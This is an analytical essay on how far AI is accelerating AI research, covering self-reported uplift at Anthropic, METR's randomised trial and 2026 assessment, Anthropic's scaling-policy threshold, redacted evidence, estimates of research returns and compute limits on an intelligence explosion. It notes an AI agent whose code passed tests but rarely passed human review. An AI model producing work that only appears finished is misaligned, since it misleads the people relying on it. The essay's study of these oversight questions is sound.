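Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. In its August 2026 Risk Report, the company said Claude writes a "large majority" of the code merged into its products, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports. That share doesn't account for the work engineers still do in deciding what to build and judging whether the result is any good.

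The limit that reduced a 23% faster kernel to a 1% saving also applies to a working week. Suppose an engineer spends 40% of the week writing code, and AI makes that part eight times as fast. The same work then takes 65% of a week, an uplift of 1.54. Even if writing code took no time, the uplift would be only 1.67. It can exceed that only if AI also speeds up other parts of the job, such as planning experiments and interpreting results.

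Some of the extra code goes into work that nobody would have done by hand. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and held 53 longer interviews. HotNews.ro's *O companie evaluată la 350 de miliarde de dolari* reports that 27% of their work with Claude was on tasks they would not otherwise have done. These tasks have some value, but probably less than those staff already thought worth doing without AI. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that employees could then hand over at most 20% of their work completely, mainly the tedious parts.

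Code that passes its tests may still be unfinished. In an experiment described in METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025), an AI agent attempted a small set of real software tasks. Its code often passed every test but very rarely passed human review. Someone has to repair such code before a project can use it, and a count of passed tests leaves out the time this repair takes.

### The randomised trial of early 2025

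METR took those tasks from a randomised trial that measured how long developers took to finish their work. Sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 tasks in mature open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid the use of AI. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

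According to the abstract, reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, the developers expected beforehand that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed that it had cut their time by 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they could use AI. In terms of uplift, they thought AI had made them 1.25 times as fast, when it had made them 0.84 times as fast.

Random assignment makes this better evidence of cause and effect than any survey, but it covers a narrow case. The developers knew their projects extremely well, so they had less to gain from an assistant, and the models are now old. METR calls the result a snapshot of early 2025 in one setting. It provides almost no evidence about how fast an AI laboratory works in late 2026. The result remains important because skilled developers misjudged whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down, even immediately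 after doing the work.

### Self-reported productivity

That finding matters because most figures from inside AI companies are self-reports. *wunan's shortform*, a LessWrong thread, quotes a summary of an Anthropic system card, the document a company publishes with a new model. Heavy users of the model had reported a median uplift of 2 and a mean of more than 3, a gap that a few very high answers can produce. Commenters doubted the figures, and one pointed to METR's trial.

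With the more capable Claude Mythos, the self-reported figure rose to about 4. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, this would literally mean that Anthropic would be equally well off if it lost its AI systems but its technical staff did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research calls this kind of speed-up "serial labor acceleration" and considers a value of 4 very unlikely. In the debate that followed, one low-confidence guess was about 1.55 for all work and 1.75 for research engineering alone.

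According to The Indian Express, the figure reached 12 because staff later reported twice the gain with an unreleased internal model that they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered these answers very weak evidence. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR objected that employees had put little effort into answering informal Slack polls, and that an individual's gain is not the same as the company's.

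The question is also ambiguous, because uplift could mean how much more work researchers do or how much faster research advances. Suppose a researcher has AI run twelve analyses in a week, each of which would take her a week by hand. She could truthfully report an uplift of 12. Without AI, though, she would have run only the most promising analysis. The other eleven may have added little, so her research may have advanced much less than twelve times as fast.

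METR had raised similar problems in May 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's February Risk Report. METR (2026) found that the company's survey of model use provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people find such questions hard to answer accurately. METR also criticised the report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

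The increase in the self-reports may be more informative than their level. If employees always exaggerated by the same factor, a doubling within months would still be a real doubling. But nobody has shown that the exaggeration stays constant, and enthusiasm for a new model could easily increase it.

### How much of the research AI leads

Anthropic also tracks the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision. In September 2026 it put this share at 26% for August, up from less than 1% in February, based on ratings by its own models. Mowshowitz quotes the researcher Benjamin Todd, whose extrapolation has Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027 and coming close to automating it fully by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the remaining work is no harder to hand over than the work Claude already leads.

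The speedup from AI depends on more than its share of the work. If AI did 26% of the work without using any staff time, and nothing else changed, people would finish the rest in 74% of the time, an uplift of 1.35. The true figure could be higher because Claude also helps with research that people lead, or lower if supervision takes a lot of time or the work that is easiest to hand over contributes least to the next model.

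OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". The company means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. The claim rests on OpenAI's own measurements. Help Net Security reported that a person still had to intervene in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's next goal is to build, by March 2028, an AI researcher that can make progress in deep learning and alignment.

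### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's November 2026 report uses the speed at which Anthropic's models improved as its main evidence, which avoids having to infer progress from code or survey answers. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

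METR expected to find little acceleration. It reasoned that improvements become harder to find and that progress depends on compute, so a clear acceleration would probably require a remarkable increase in some other input. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. After seeing the internal data, most of the METR staff on the project concluded that progress was probably twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025. They disagreed among themselves, and said that a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them.

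METR got the factor of 1.9 by comparing how fast scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI rose before and after October 2025. A trend over a single year depends heavily on its latest points, and some of those came from models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express lists three of these models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. They finished training between July and October 2026.

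Mowshowitz argues that without the internal models, the scores could also fit a single jump when Mythos appeared, with the same rate of progress before and after. The apparent acceleration from a single jump shrinks over time. Suppose an index normally rises by 15 points a year, and one unusually good model adds a further 10 points once. The index rises 25 points that year, or 1.67 times the normal rate. Over two years, it rises 40 points instead of 30, and the ratio falls to 1.33. The internal models continued the faster trend after Mythos, so a single jump no longer explains the data well. Including them raised the estimated acceleration from 1.7, the figure in Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, to 1.9.

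The estimate still depends on how METR analysed the data. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, a wider range than the 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's early scores understated what its models could do, which would make the recent rise look too steep. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the comparison with other developers would be misleading.

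The scores also cover only well-specified tasks, meaning those that a program or another language model can grade. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani) reports METR's caution that the acceleration may not extend to "messy" tasks, which are harder to define. This is a serious limitation, because deciding what to research is a messy task. However, METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen further and that the index had sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's summary, lists both among the reasons the estimate could be too low.

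METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause of the acceleration, and a steady contribution from compute can't explain a change of pace. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI as of October 2026. METR thought other factors had probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI's share had grown since.

If AI accounts for 80% of an increase from 1 to 1.9, the other causes alone would have raised the pace of progress to 1.18. In that case, AI multiplied the pace by about 1.6. This figure excludes the help that AI already gave before October 2025, which is part of the baseline.

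Anthropic's staff told METR that AI sped up research mainly by assisting people, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. AI still could not make major contributions on its own in the most important stages of training. The pace of research therefore seems to have doubled while people still made the main decisions.

### How a large uplift becomes a twofold pace

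In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) explains how researchers' self-reports of a 12-fold uplift could be compatible with a pace of progress that has only doubled. She works backwards from the pace of progress to estimate researchers' uplift. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

Progress in capability comes from better algorithms and more training compute. If each normally contributes one unit a year, the total is two. Doubling that to four while compute still contributes one requires three units from algorithms, triple the usual amount. If algorithms normally contribute two units and compute one, doubling the total from three to six requires five units from algorithms, or 2.5 times the usual amount. Cotra gives the same range, 2.5 to 3, but widens it to between 2 and 3 because the size and cause of the speed-up are uncertain.

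Better algorithms require both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that research output is proportional to the square root of each. If experimental compute stays the same, doubling output then takes four times as much labour.

Those figures would be enough to double the pace at the start. But at the higher pace researchers use up the easier improvements faster, so the uplift has to keep growing to compensate. Cotra therefore raises her estimate of the present uplift to about 10, as if each researcher had ten days for every day that passed outside. She stresses that this is not the same as giving every researcher nine colleagues, who would get in each other's way.

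The match between 10 and the self-reported 12 is weak support for either number, because Cotra's calculation starts from METR's estimate of the pace, and squaring makes any error in that estimate much larger. The next table applies her method, without the adjustment for harder problems, to METR's central figure and to both ends of its plausible range. It uses the two splits between algorithms and compute from the example above.

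| Pace of capability gains relative to before | Required pace of algorithmic progress | Required labour uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.45–1.6 | 2.1–2.6 |
| 1.9 | 2.35–2.8 | 5.5–7.8 |
| 3 | 4–5 | 16–25 |

METR's evidence is therefore compatible with an uplift of a little over 2 and with one above 16. The result also depends on the square-root rule. Staff would need less extra labour than the rule implies if AI helps them get more information from each experiment, and more if labour can't easily make up for a shortage of compute.

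### Anthropic's threshold of two years' progress in one

Whether the factor is just below or just above 2 has practical consequences for Anthropic. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets rules for managing the risks of its models, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, under the version in force since July 2026, the threshold is met only if Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if automation, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs, plausibly explains the increase.

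Anthropic's public estimates stayed below a twofold speedup until the autumn. Its August Risk Report described research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR also read a less definite private version, in which the company's central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

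In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgement that the public version of the Risk Report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

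Mowshowitz reports that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, gave an estimate of at least 1.5. By early November, Anthropic had told prospective investors in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra interprets METR's report and the policy to mean that the company had already crossed it.

Her conclusion is plausible, but METR's estimate of 1.9 doesn't establish it. The confidence interval extends well below 2, and METR's baseline differs from the policy's. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. METR lists an unusually slow start at Anthropic as a possible source of error. If the fastest earlier rate was 20% above METR's baseline, for example, the factor would fall from 1.9 to 1.58. METR attributes only 80% of the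 increase to AI, but the second condition can still be met because the policy does not require AI to have caused all of it.

### The redacted evidence

Outsiders can't check much of this reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose the removals and to state which findings depended on the missing material. A table in the report lists which important evidence METR could and could not discuss.

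Despite the redactions, readers can still see the benchmark trend, including the points for unreleased models. But as Cotra notes, Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI, so readers largely have to trust METR on the 80% figure. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. It adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine them.

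Brinsa objects that the public got the conclusion without the evidence. Mowshowitz would also have preferred fewer redactions, particularly of the analysis of possible bottlenecks, but accepts them if the report could not have been published without them. He supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, so investors as well as safety researchers have a reason to want the details.

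ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the company had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. He defended the decision by saying that the causes of the speed-up are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that concern METR. This is a reasonable argument for withholding technical methods, but a weaker one for withholding evidence about how much of the acceleration AI caused, unless that evidence would reveal the methods. METR did find that some redactions were hard even to describe without disclosing sensitive information.

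Reliance on unpublished evidence also limits outside scrutiny. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic's February Risk Report relied heavily on unpublished tests, internal monitoring and the staff survey, although Anthropic requested no specific redactions that METR had to comment on. McCandlish said that Anthropic would publish within weeks its own analysis of the pace of progress, including where the company stands relative to its threshold.

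## How much progress extra research effort buys

How much progress AI's added research effort produces depends on the returns to research, *r*. Researchers can't observe *r* directly, so they infer it by comparing how fast a field has improved with how fast its research effort has grown.

### Dividing one growth rate by another

In steady growth, efficiency grows *r* times as fast as research effort, so

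*r* = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort.

The simplest way to do this division is to count doublings. If efficiency triples in a year while research effort doubles, efficiency has doubled 1.58 times for one doubling of effort, so *r* is 1.58.

The formula works only while the pace of progress stays roughly constant. If a field hires rapidly for ten years and then stops, its larger staff will keep making progress, but research effort will no longer be growing. The formula would then divide a positive growth rate by zero and give an infinite *r*. Early in a hiring boom, the formula underestimates *r*, because effort is growing quickly while the pace of progress is still rising to its new level.

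Cunningham and colleagues consider the formula a reasonable benchmark because algorithmic progress has been smooth in the past, but they don't expect it to hold if AI starts to accelerate research. METR found that Anthropic's models have improved nearly twice as fast since October 2025, which suggests that progress there may no longer be smooth.

The error can be large. Erdil and colleagues studied Stockfish, an open-source chess program, using data from 2013 to 2024. Its efficiency grew by 55% a year, while the number of tests its developers ran on proposed changes grew by 23% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an *r* of 2.4, above the threshold of 1. Fitting the whole Jones equation to the same data gives 0.83, which is below the threshold.

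The fit gives a lower figure because it treats Stockfish's rapid progress as temporary. At an *r* of 0.83, testing that grows by 23% a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year. The fitted exponents, 0.39 for λ (crowding) and 0.48 for β (the rate at which ideas become harder to find), are so small that the pace of progress takes many years to settle. Simply dividing the growth rates can therefore give a misleading estimate of *r*, even with a decade of data.

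Fitting the whole equation requires at least four measurements of efficiency over time, which most fields don't have. Research effort and efficiency must also follow visibly different paths. If both grow smoothly, the data determine only *r*, not λ and β separately.

### Falling research productivity in the wider economy

The best-known estimates come from outside AI. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors argued that the same amount of research effort was producing less and less progress in many industries. They also studied the US economy as a whole, measuring progress by total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that added workers and capital don't explain.

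According to Erdil and colleagues, the economy's productivity grew by 1.41% a year between 1948 and 2014, while research effort grew by 5.15% a year. Over the whole period, effort rose nearly 30-fold and productivity about 2.5-fold. Bloom's group put *r* at about 0.32, which means that research effort must rise almost ninefold each time productivity doubles to keep growth steady. Erdil and colleagues fitted the equation to the same data and got about 0.25, which means that effort must rise 16-fold.

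If AI research had returns like these, full automation on a fixed stock of chips would not come close to the threshold. But the estimate depends heavily on how Bloom's group measured research effort. They divided national spending on intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college, a group that changed greatly between 1948 and 2014. Erdil and colleagues tested this measure and could not rule out that it had no effect on productivity.

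Research effort is hard to measure. Bloom's group wanted to include the falling price of light, which has good data, but couldn't work out which research to count, because electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs all made light cheaper and each came from a different line of research.

Returns also vary widely between technologies. Eth and Davidson cite Davidson's earlier estimates that *r* has been about 7 for computer hardware over its history and about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022. They warn that both figures may be somewhat too high. Even so, the gap between 0.3 and 5 makes an average for the whole economy a poor guide to any one field, including AI.

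### Estimates for separate software fields

Software is a closer comparison. Besides chess, Erdil and colleagues estimated *r* for four fields:

- computer vision;
- reinforcement learning, where they measured how much practice a program needs to learn a task;
- SAT solvers, which work out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once;
- linear programming, a method for finding the best use of limited resources.

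| Field | Period | *r* from dividing growth rates | *r* from fitting the equation | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 2013–2024 | 2.4 | 0.83 | 0.58–1.07 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |

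The range for chess follows from the estimate's standard error of 0.15. Four of the five central estimates are above 1, but only the range for SAT solvers is entirely above 1.

The chess estimate uses 255 measurements of efficiency. For each of the other fields, Erdil and colleagues had just one, the average rate of improvement over the whole period. They therefore started from a broad assumption about *r*, with a 90% range from about 0.03 to 37, and used that one measurement to narrow it. This method gives a usable range, but it can't test whether the Jones equation describes the field.

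The figure for SAT solvers is especially weak because nobody had measured their average rate of improvement directly. Erdil and colleagues combined a published claim that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware with the usual rule that hardware doubles in efficiency every two years. That pace is much slower than the nine-month doubling in computer vision. But SAT solvers still have a higher *r* because their research community grew by only about 9% a year, compared with about 90% for vision, by Erdil and colleagues' count of people publishing in each field.

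Epoch AI gives chess the most weight because it has the best data, and treats the result as weak evidence against an explosion driven by software alone. The threshold condition concerns the computing needed to run AI researchers. Chess also fits this condition better than vision does, because the chess data measure the computing time a finished program needs, while the vision data measure the computing used in training. But improving a chess program may have little in common with improving a language model.

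### Eth and Davidson's adjustments

Eth and Davidson start from the same estimates but give most weight to computer vision, which they consider closest to current AI research. They add that Epoch AI found an *r* at least as high for language models in a preliminary internal analysis.

They also make a rough estimate for algorithms of all kinds. The median family of algorithms improved by 28% a year on large problems, while US programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year, which implies an *r* of about 4. They advise particular caution with this figure. Most programmers and computer science graduates never work on improving basic algorithms, so their numbers are a poor measure of the research effort that produced the gains.

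Eth and Davidson then raise the estimates for two reasons. Most of the data cover only training efficiency, but companies also improve models after training, for instance with better scaffolds, and find ways to run them faster. These gains multiply the gains from training, so including them might double *r*. The data also leave out new abilities, which Eth and Davidson think have mattered more than efficiency. Including them might double *r* again.

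Applying both adjustments in full to the vision estimate of 1.4 would give 5.6. Eth and Davidson settle on a range of about 1 to 4, by judgement rather than calculation.

Finally, Eth and Davidson halve the range to about 0.5 to 2, because researchers made the past gains while their supply of computing power was growing. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers could run fewer experiments. They would also lose a regular source of easy discoveries, since each increase in computing power has let them try algorithms that only work at the new scale. Eth and Davidson expect *r* to be near the bottom of the range if progress depends on large experiments, and near the top if methods that need little computing power, such as better prompts and scaffolds, can achieve a lot.

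The final range runs from well below the threshold to well above it, and each adjustment is large enough to move a central estimate across it. None of the adjustments comes from measuring *r*. Eth and Davidson conclude that an explosion is "at least decently likely" if AI automates all the research and nobody deliberately slows it down. The range is a reason to take an explosion seriously, but it doesn't show that one is more likely than not.

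Eth and Davidson's *r* also covers more than the *r* in Cunningham and colleagues' condition, because it counts a new ability by how much it adds to AI's research output. Cunningham and colleagues' condition captures that effect separately, in the two elasticities that link algorithms to capability and capability to research effort. Using Eth and Davidson's adjusted figure in that condition would therefore count the same gain twice.

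### How fast algorithms improve

For language models, researchers disagree even about the numerator of the fraction, which is the yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues compare several estimates. Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate 3-fold growth per year for pre-training. For the whole process, including later training, Whitfill and colleagues (2025) estimate 3.5-fold and Ho (2026) estimates 10-fold. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) argue that progress in pre-training depends on model size, and estimate 1.5-fold for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest.

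The next table shows the *r* that each estimate implies if research effort doubles or triples every year. These growth rates roughly match staff growth at leading AI companies.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | *r* if effort doubles yearly | *r* if effort triples yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| Pre-training, largest models | 2.5-fold | 1.32 | 0.83 |
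| Pre-training, all sizes | 3-fold | 1.58 | 1.00 |
| Whole process, lower estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.81 | 1.14 |
| Whole process, higher estimate | 10-fold | 3.32 | 2.10 |

The highest *r* in the table is nine times the lowest, and even a single estimate leaves a wide range. Eth and Davidson report that the 3-fold figure corresponds to a doubling time of about 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. If effort triples every year, that interval alone allows an *r* between 0.54 and 1.51.

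Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Estimates for pre-training leave out what companies do to a model afterwards, and Eth and Davidson cite evidence that a single later improvement can help on particular tasks as much as increasing training compute more than fivefold. Another measure is the amount of text that a dollar buys from a model of given ability. This has doubled about every 3.6 months since November 2021, or grown roughly 10-fold a year, but some of that growth comes from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Eth and Davidson compromise on a doubling time of 6 months, or a 4-fold gain each year.

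Recent data are also poor. Cunningham and colleagues note that estimates of the compute used to train models since 2024 are uncertain, and without reliable figures nobody can say how much of a new model's improvement came from better algorithms. AI companies know how much compute they used and could settle this part of the question by publishing those figures.

### How fast research effort grows

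Research effort is harder still to measure, because it combines people, experiments and AI systems. Cunningham and colleagues add up the growth of each input, weighted by its share of research spending:

growth of effort = (staff share × growth of staff) + (experimental compute share × growth of experimental compute) + (inference compute share × growth of inference compute).

The weights assume that companies divide their spending to get the most research for their money. If another dollar spent on chips would produce more research than another dollar spent on salaries, a company should move money from salaries to chips until an extra dollar on either produces the same amount. At that point, each input's share of spending equals the elasticity of research effort to that input. If companies misjudge what helps research, the shares reflect only their beliefs about what helps.

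Headcount is the easiest of these inputs to find, and Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that it has grown 2- to 3-fold a year at leading AI companies. But headcount includes salespeople and lawyers, and a company that hires quickly may not keep finding people as good as its existing staff. If headcount grows faster than useful research labour, estimates of *r* based on it will be too low.

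Counting only a company's own staff also leaves out ideas from outside. For instance, language models use "residual connections", shortcuts between layers of a network that became popular in computer vision. Research effort has probably grown more slowly at universities than at AI companies, so including university research would lower the estimated growth of effort and raise the estimate of *r*. But counting all vision research would include too much, since most of it has contributed nothing to language models.

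Leaving out experimental compute makes *r* look too high if compute has grown faster than staff, because progress that came partly from additional chips is attributed to researchers alone. If efficiency triples every year while staff numbers double, counting staff alone gives an *r* of 1.58. But if compute for experiments also grows 3.3-fold a year, in line with Cunningham and colleagues' figure for the total supply of AI chips, *r* is lower. With weights of one third for staff and two thirds for compute, research effort grows 2.8-fold a year and *r* falls to 1.07.

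The weight on compute is plausible but uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models, and that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research compute for experiments and 10% for final training runs. They have no data on the inference compute companies use for research. This gap matters more as AI does more of the work. If AI labour grows faster than the other inputs and the calculation omits it, the progress it produces will inflate the estimate of *r*.

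Cunningham and colleagues assume in their own calculation that staff, experimental compute and algorithmic efficiency all triple every year, which makes *r* exactly 1. This value is a convenient round figure, so it is not evidence that AI research is exactly at the threshold.

Correcting past effort for compute doesn't fully solve the problem, because an explosion driven by software alone would increase AI labour but not the number of chips. Whitfill and Ho, who also worked on the estimates for software fields, calculated that if compute contributes two thirds of research effort and can't grow, doubling the labour raises effort by only 26%. The relevant *r* is then a third of the historical one, which puts their estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models below 1. Their calculation assumes that labour can partly make up for a lack of compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks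 Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examined whether it can, with inconclusive results.

The same issue complicates the comparison between chess and the other software fields. The chess estimate measures effort by the number of tests, so it counts experiments, while the others count only authors. It is also the only estimate with a central value below 1. This is a single case and may be a coincidence, but we would expect it if counting only people overstates *r*.

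### Replacing history with experiments

Ho and Whitfill argue that existing records can't add much more to the debate and that experiments are now the best way to make progress. Historical data don't show what would have happened with the same researchers and fewer chips, because the numbers of researchers and chips usually grew together. An experiment can change one while holding the other constant.

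Ho and Whitfill propose three kinds of experiment. One would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much they improve an algorithm. If those with small budgets did nearly as well, a fixed stock of chips would be less of an obstacle to an explosion. Another would test whether improvements found in small training runs still work in large ones. If they do, researchers could avoid many large experiments. The third would separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training data, for example by training models with each combination of old and new algorithms and data. If most of the gains came from data, Ho and Whitfill would consider an explosion less likely, although AI can also help produce good data.

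Cunningham and colleagues suggest a similar trial inside AI companies, which would give teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute. To reduce the cost, they suggest replacing some of the human labour with AI labour. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute or both. Their answers may be unreliable, given METR's experience with self-reported productivity.

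A short trial of this kind would measure only part of *r*. It would measure λ, how much extra resources speed up work now, but not β, how quickly improvements become harder to find. It would also miss duplicated work between teams. To measure β, researchers would have to follow work on the same problem until the easy improvements ran out. The NanoGPT speedrun comes close to this, but METR's cost estimates for it, which put β near zero, cover only a short stretch of progress.

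Ho and Whitfill don't claim that experiments would settle the question. Results from a few teams might not apply to millions of AI researchers working at once. Testing whether an improvement works at the largest scale also takes as much compute as training a leading model, so only a few companies could run that experiment.

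## Limits set by compute, data and development time

Once AI can do a researcher's work, a company can add research labour far faster than it can add chips. Eth and Davidson expect AI researchers to outnumber today's leading human ones by orders of magnitude soon after full automation. The company can use its revenue to buy more chips, but a very large data centre takes one to three years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, and Meta's planned Hyperion cluster will take four to five. Training data and calendar time may also become scarce. If AI labour grows while one of these inputs stays fixed, each further increase in labour may add less to research, which would lower the loop gain.

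### Substitutes and complements

How far the gain falls depends on how well labour can replace the scarce input. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which a cost-minimising company changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour and the company then uses 2% more compute per researcher, the elasticity is 2. Inputs with an elasticity above 1 are substitutes, because more of one can largely make up for a shortage of the other. Inputs with an elasticity below 1 are complements, and a shortage of either holds back the whole process, much as an unimproved part of training limits the gain from faster kernels.

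Suppose labour *L* and experimental compute *E* both start at 1 and matter equally. With an elasticity of 2, the standard formula for research effort is

*R* = (½√*L* + ½√*E*)²,

and with an elasticity of 0.5 it is

*R* = 2 / (1/*L* + 1/*E*).

The table keeps *E* at 1 while AI labour grows. It assumes full automation, labour that grows in proportion to algorithmic efficiency, and returns to research of 3, near the top of the range of estimates for AI. In both cases, 1% more labour initially adds 0.5% to research effort, so the loop gain starts at 1.5.

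| AI labour | Research effort (elasticity 2) | Loop gain (elasticity 2) | Research effort (elasticity 0.5) | Loop gain (elasticity 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 30 | 2.7 | 1.98 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 266 | 2.9 | 1.998 | 0.003 |

If labour and experiments are substitutes, the gain approaches 3, the value it would have if experiments didn't matter. If they are complements, even a thousandfold increase in labour doesn't quite double research effort, and the acceleration ends as soon as labour has doubled. An elasticity of substitution of exactly 1, as in Cotra's square-root rule, would keep the gain at 1.5.

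In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu derive the long-run conditions for an explosion with a fixed stock of chips. If the elasticity is above 1, *r* > 1 is enough, as in the simple derivation without experiments. If it is exactly 1, *r* times labour's share of research effort must be above 1. If it is below 1, ideas would have to become easier to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because a fixed team of people could then cause an explosion without any AI.

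### Opposite answers from the same companies

To estimate the elasticity, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared each company's compute per employee with the price of labour relative to compute. Staff numbers came from the business database PitchBook, training compute and chip rental prices from Epoch AI, and wages from financial statements, job advertisements and salary websites.

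Their first model uses research compute as the input and gives an elasticity of 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. The second uses the number of experiments a company can run near the scale of its largest models, which depends on research compute divided by training compute. It gives an elasticity of −0.10. The model does not allow negative elasticities, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that more labour is useless without more experiments.

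The answers differ because compute became much cheaper while the largest models came to need far more of it. Suppose wages stay the same, the price of compute halves, and a company uses four times as much research compute per employee. Labour has become twice as expensive relative to compute, and compute per employee has risen fourfold, so the elasticity is 2. Now suppose the largest model also takes ten times as much compute to train. An experiment near that scale costs five times as much as before, and the company can run only 40% as many per employee. Counting these experiments instead of raw compute gives an elasticity of about 0.57.

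Whitfill and Wu point out that if the first model were right, taking account of the largest models' size should not have changed the estimate. But the second model relies on a cruder assumption. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. An incorrect ratio would not affect the estimate if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed, the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run changed too, and the second estimate could be badly wrong.

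The first estimate isn't secure either. Whitfill and Wu write that compute and labour were substitutes in every check of that model, but one check, which priced compute differently, gave an elasticity of 0.89. The study has so few data and such contradictory results that it is weak evidence for either answer. It does show that the answer depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models.

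### Whether better algorithms make experiments cheaper

Better algorithms might relieve a shortage of compute. If they become ten times as efficient, a company can train ten times as many models of a given ability on the same chips. This helps research whose experiments can stay small as models improve. For example, engineers can test a faster kernel without a large training run, and the Muon optimizer, invented for the NanoGPT speedrun, also worked in a far larger model.

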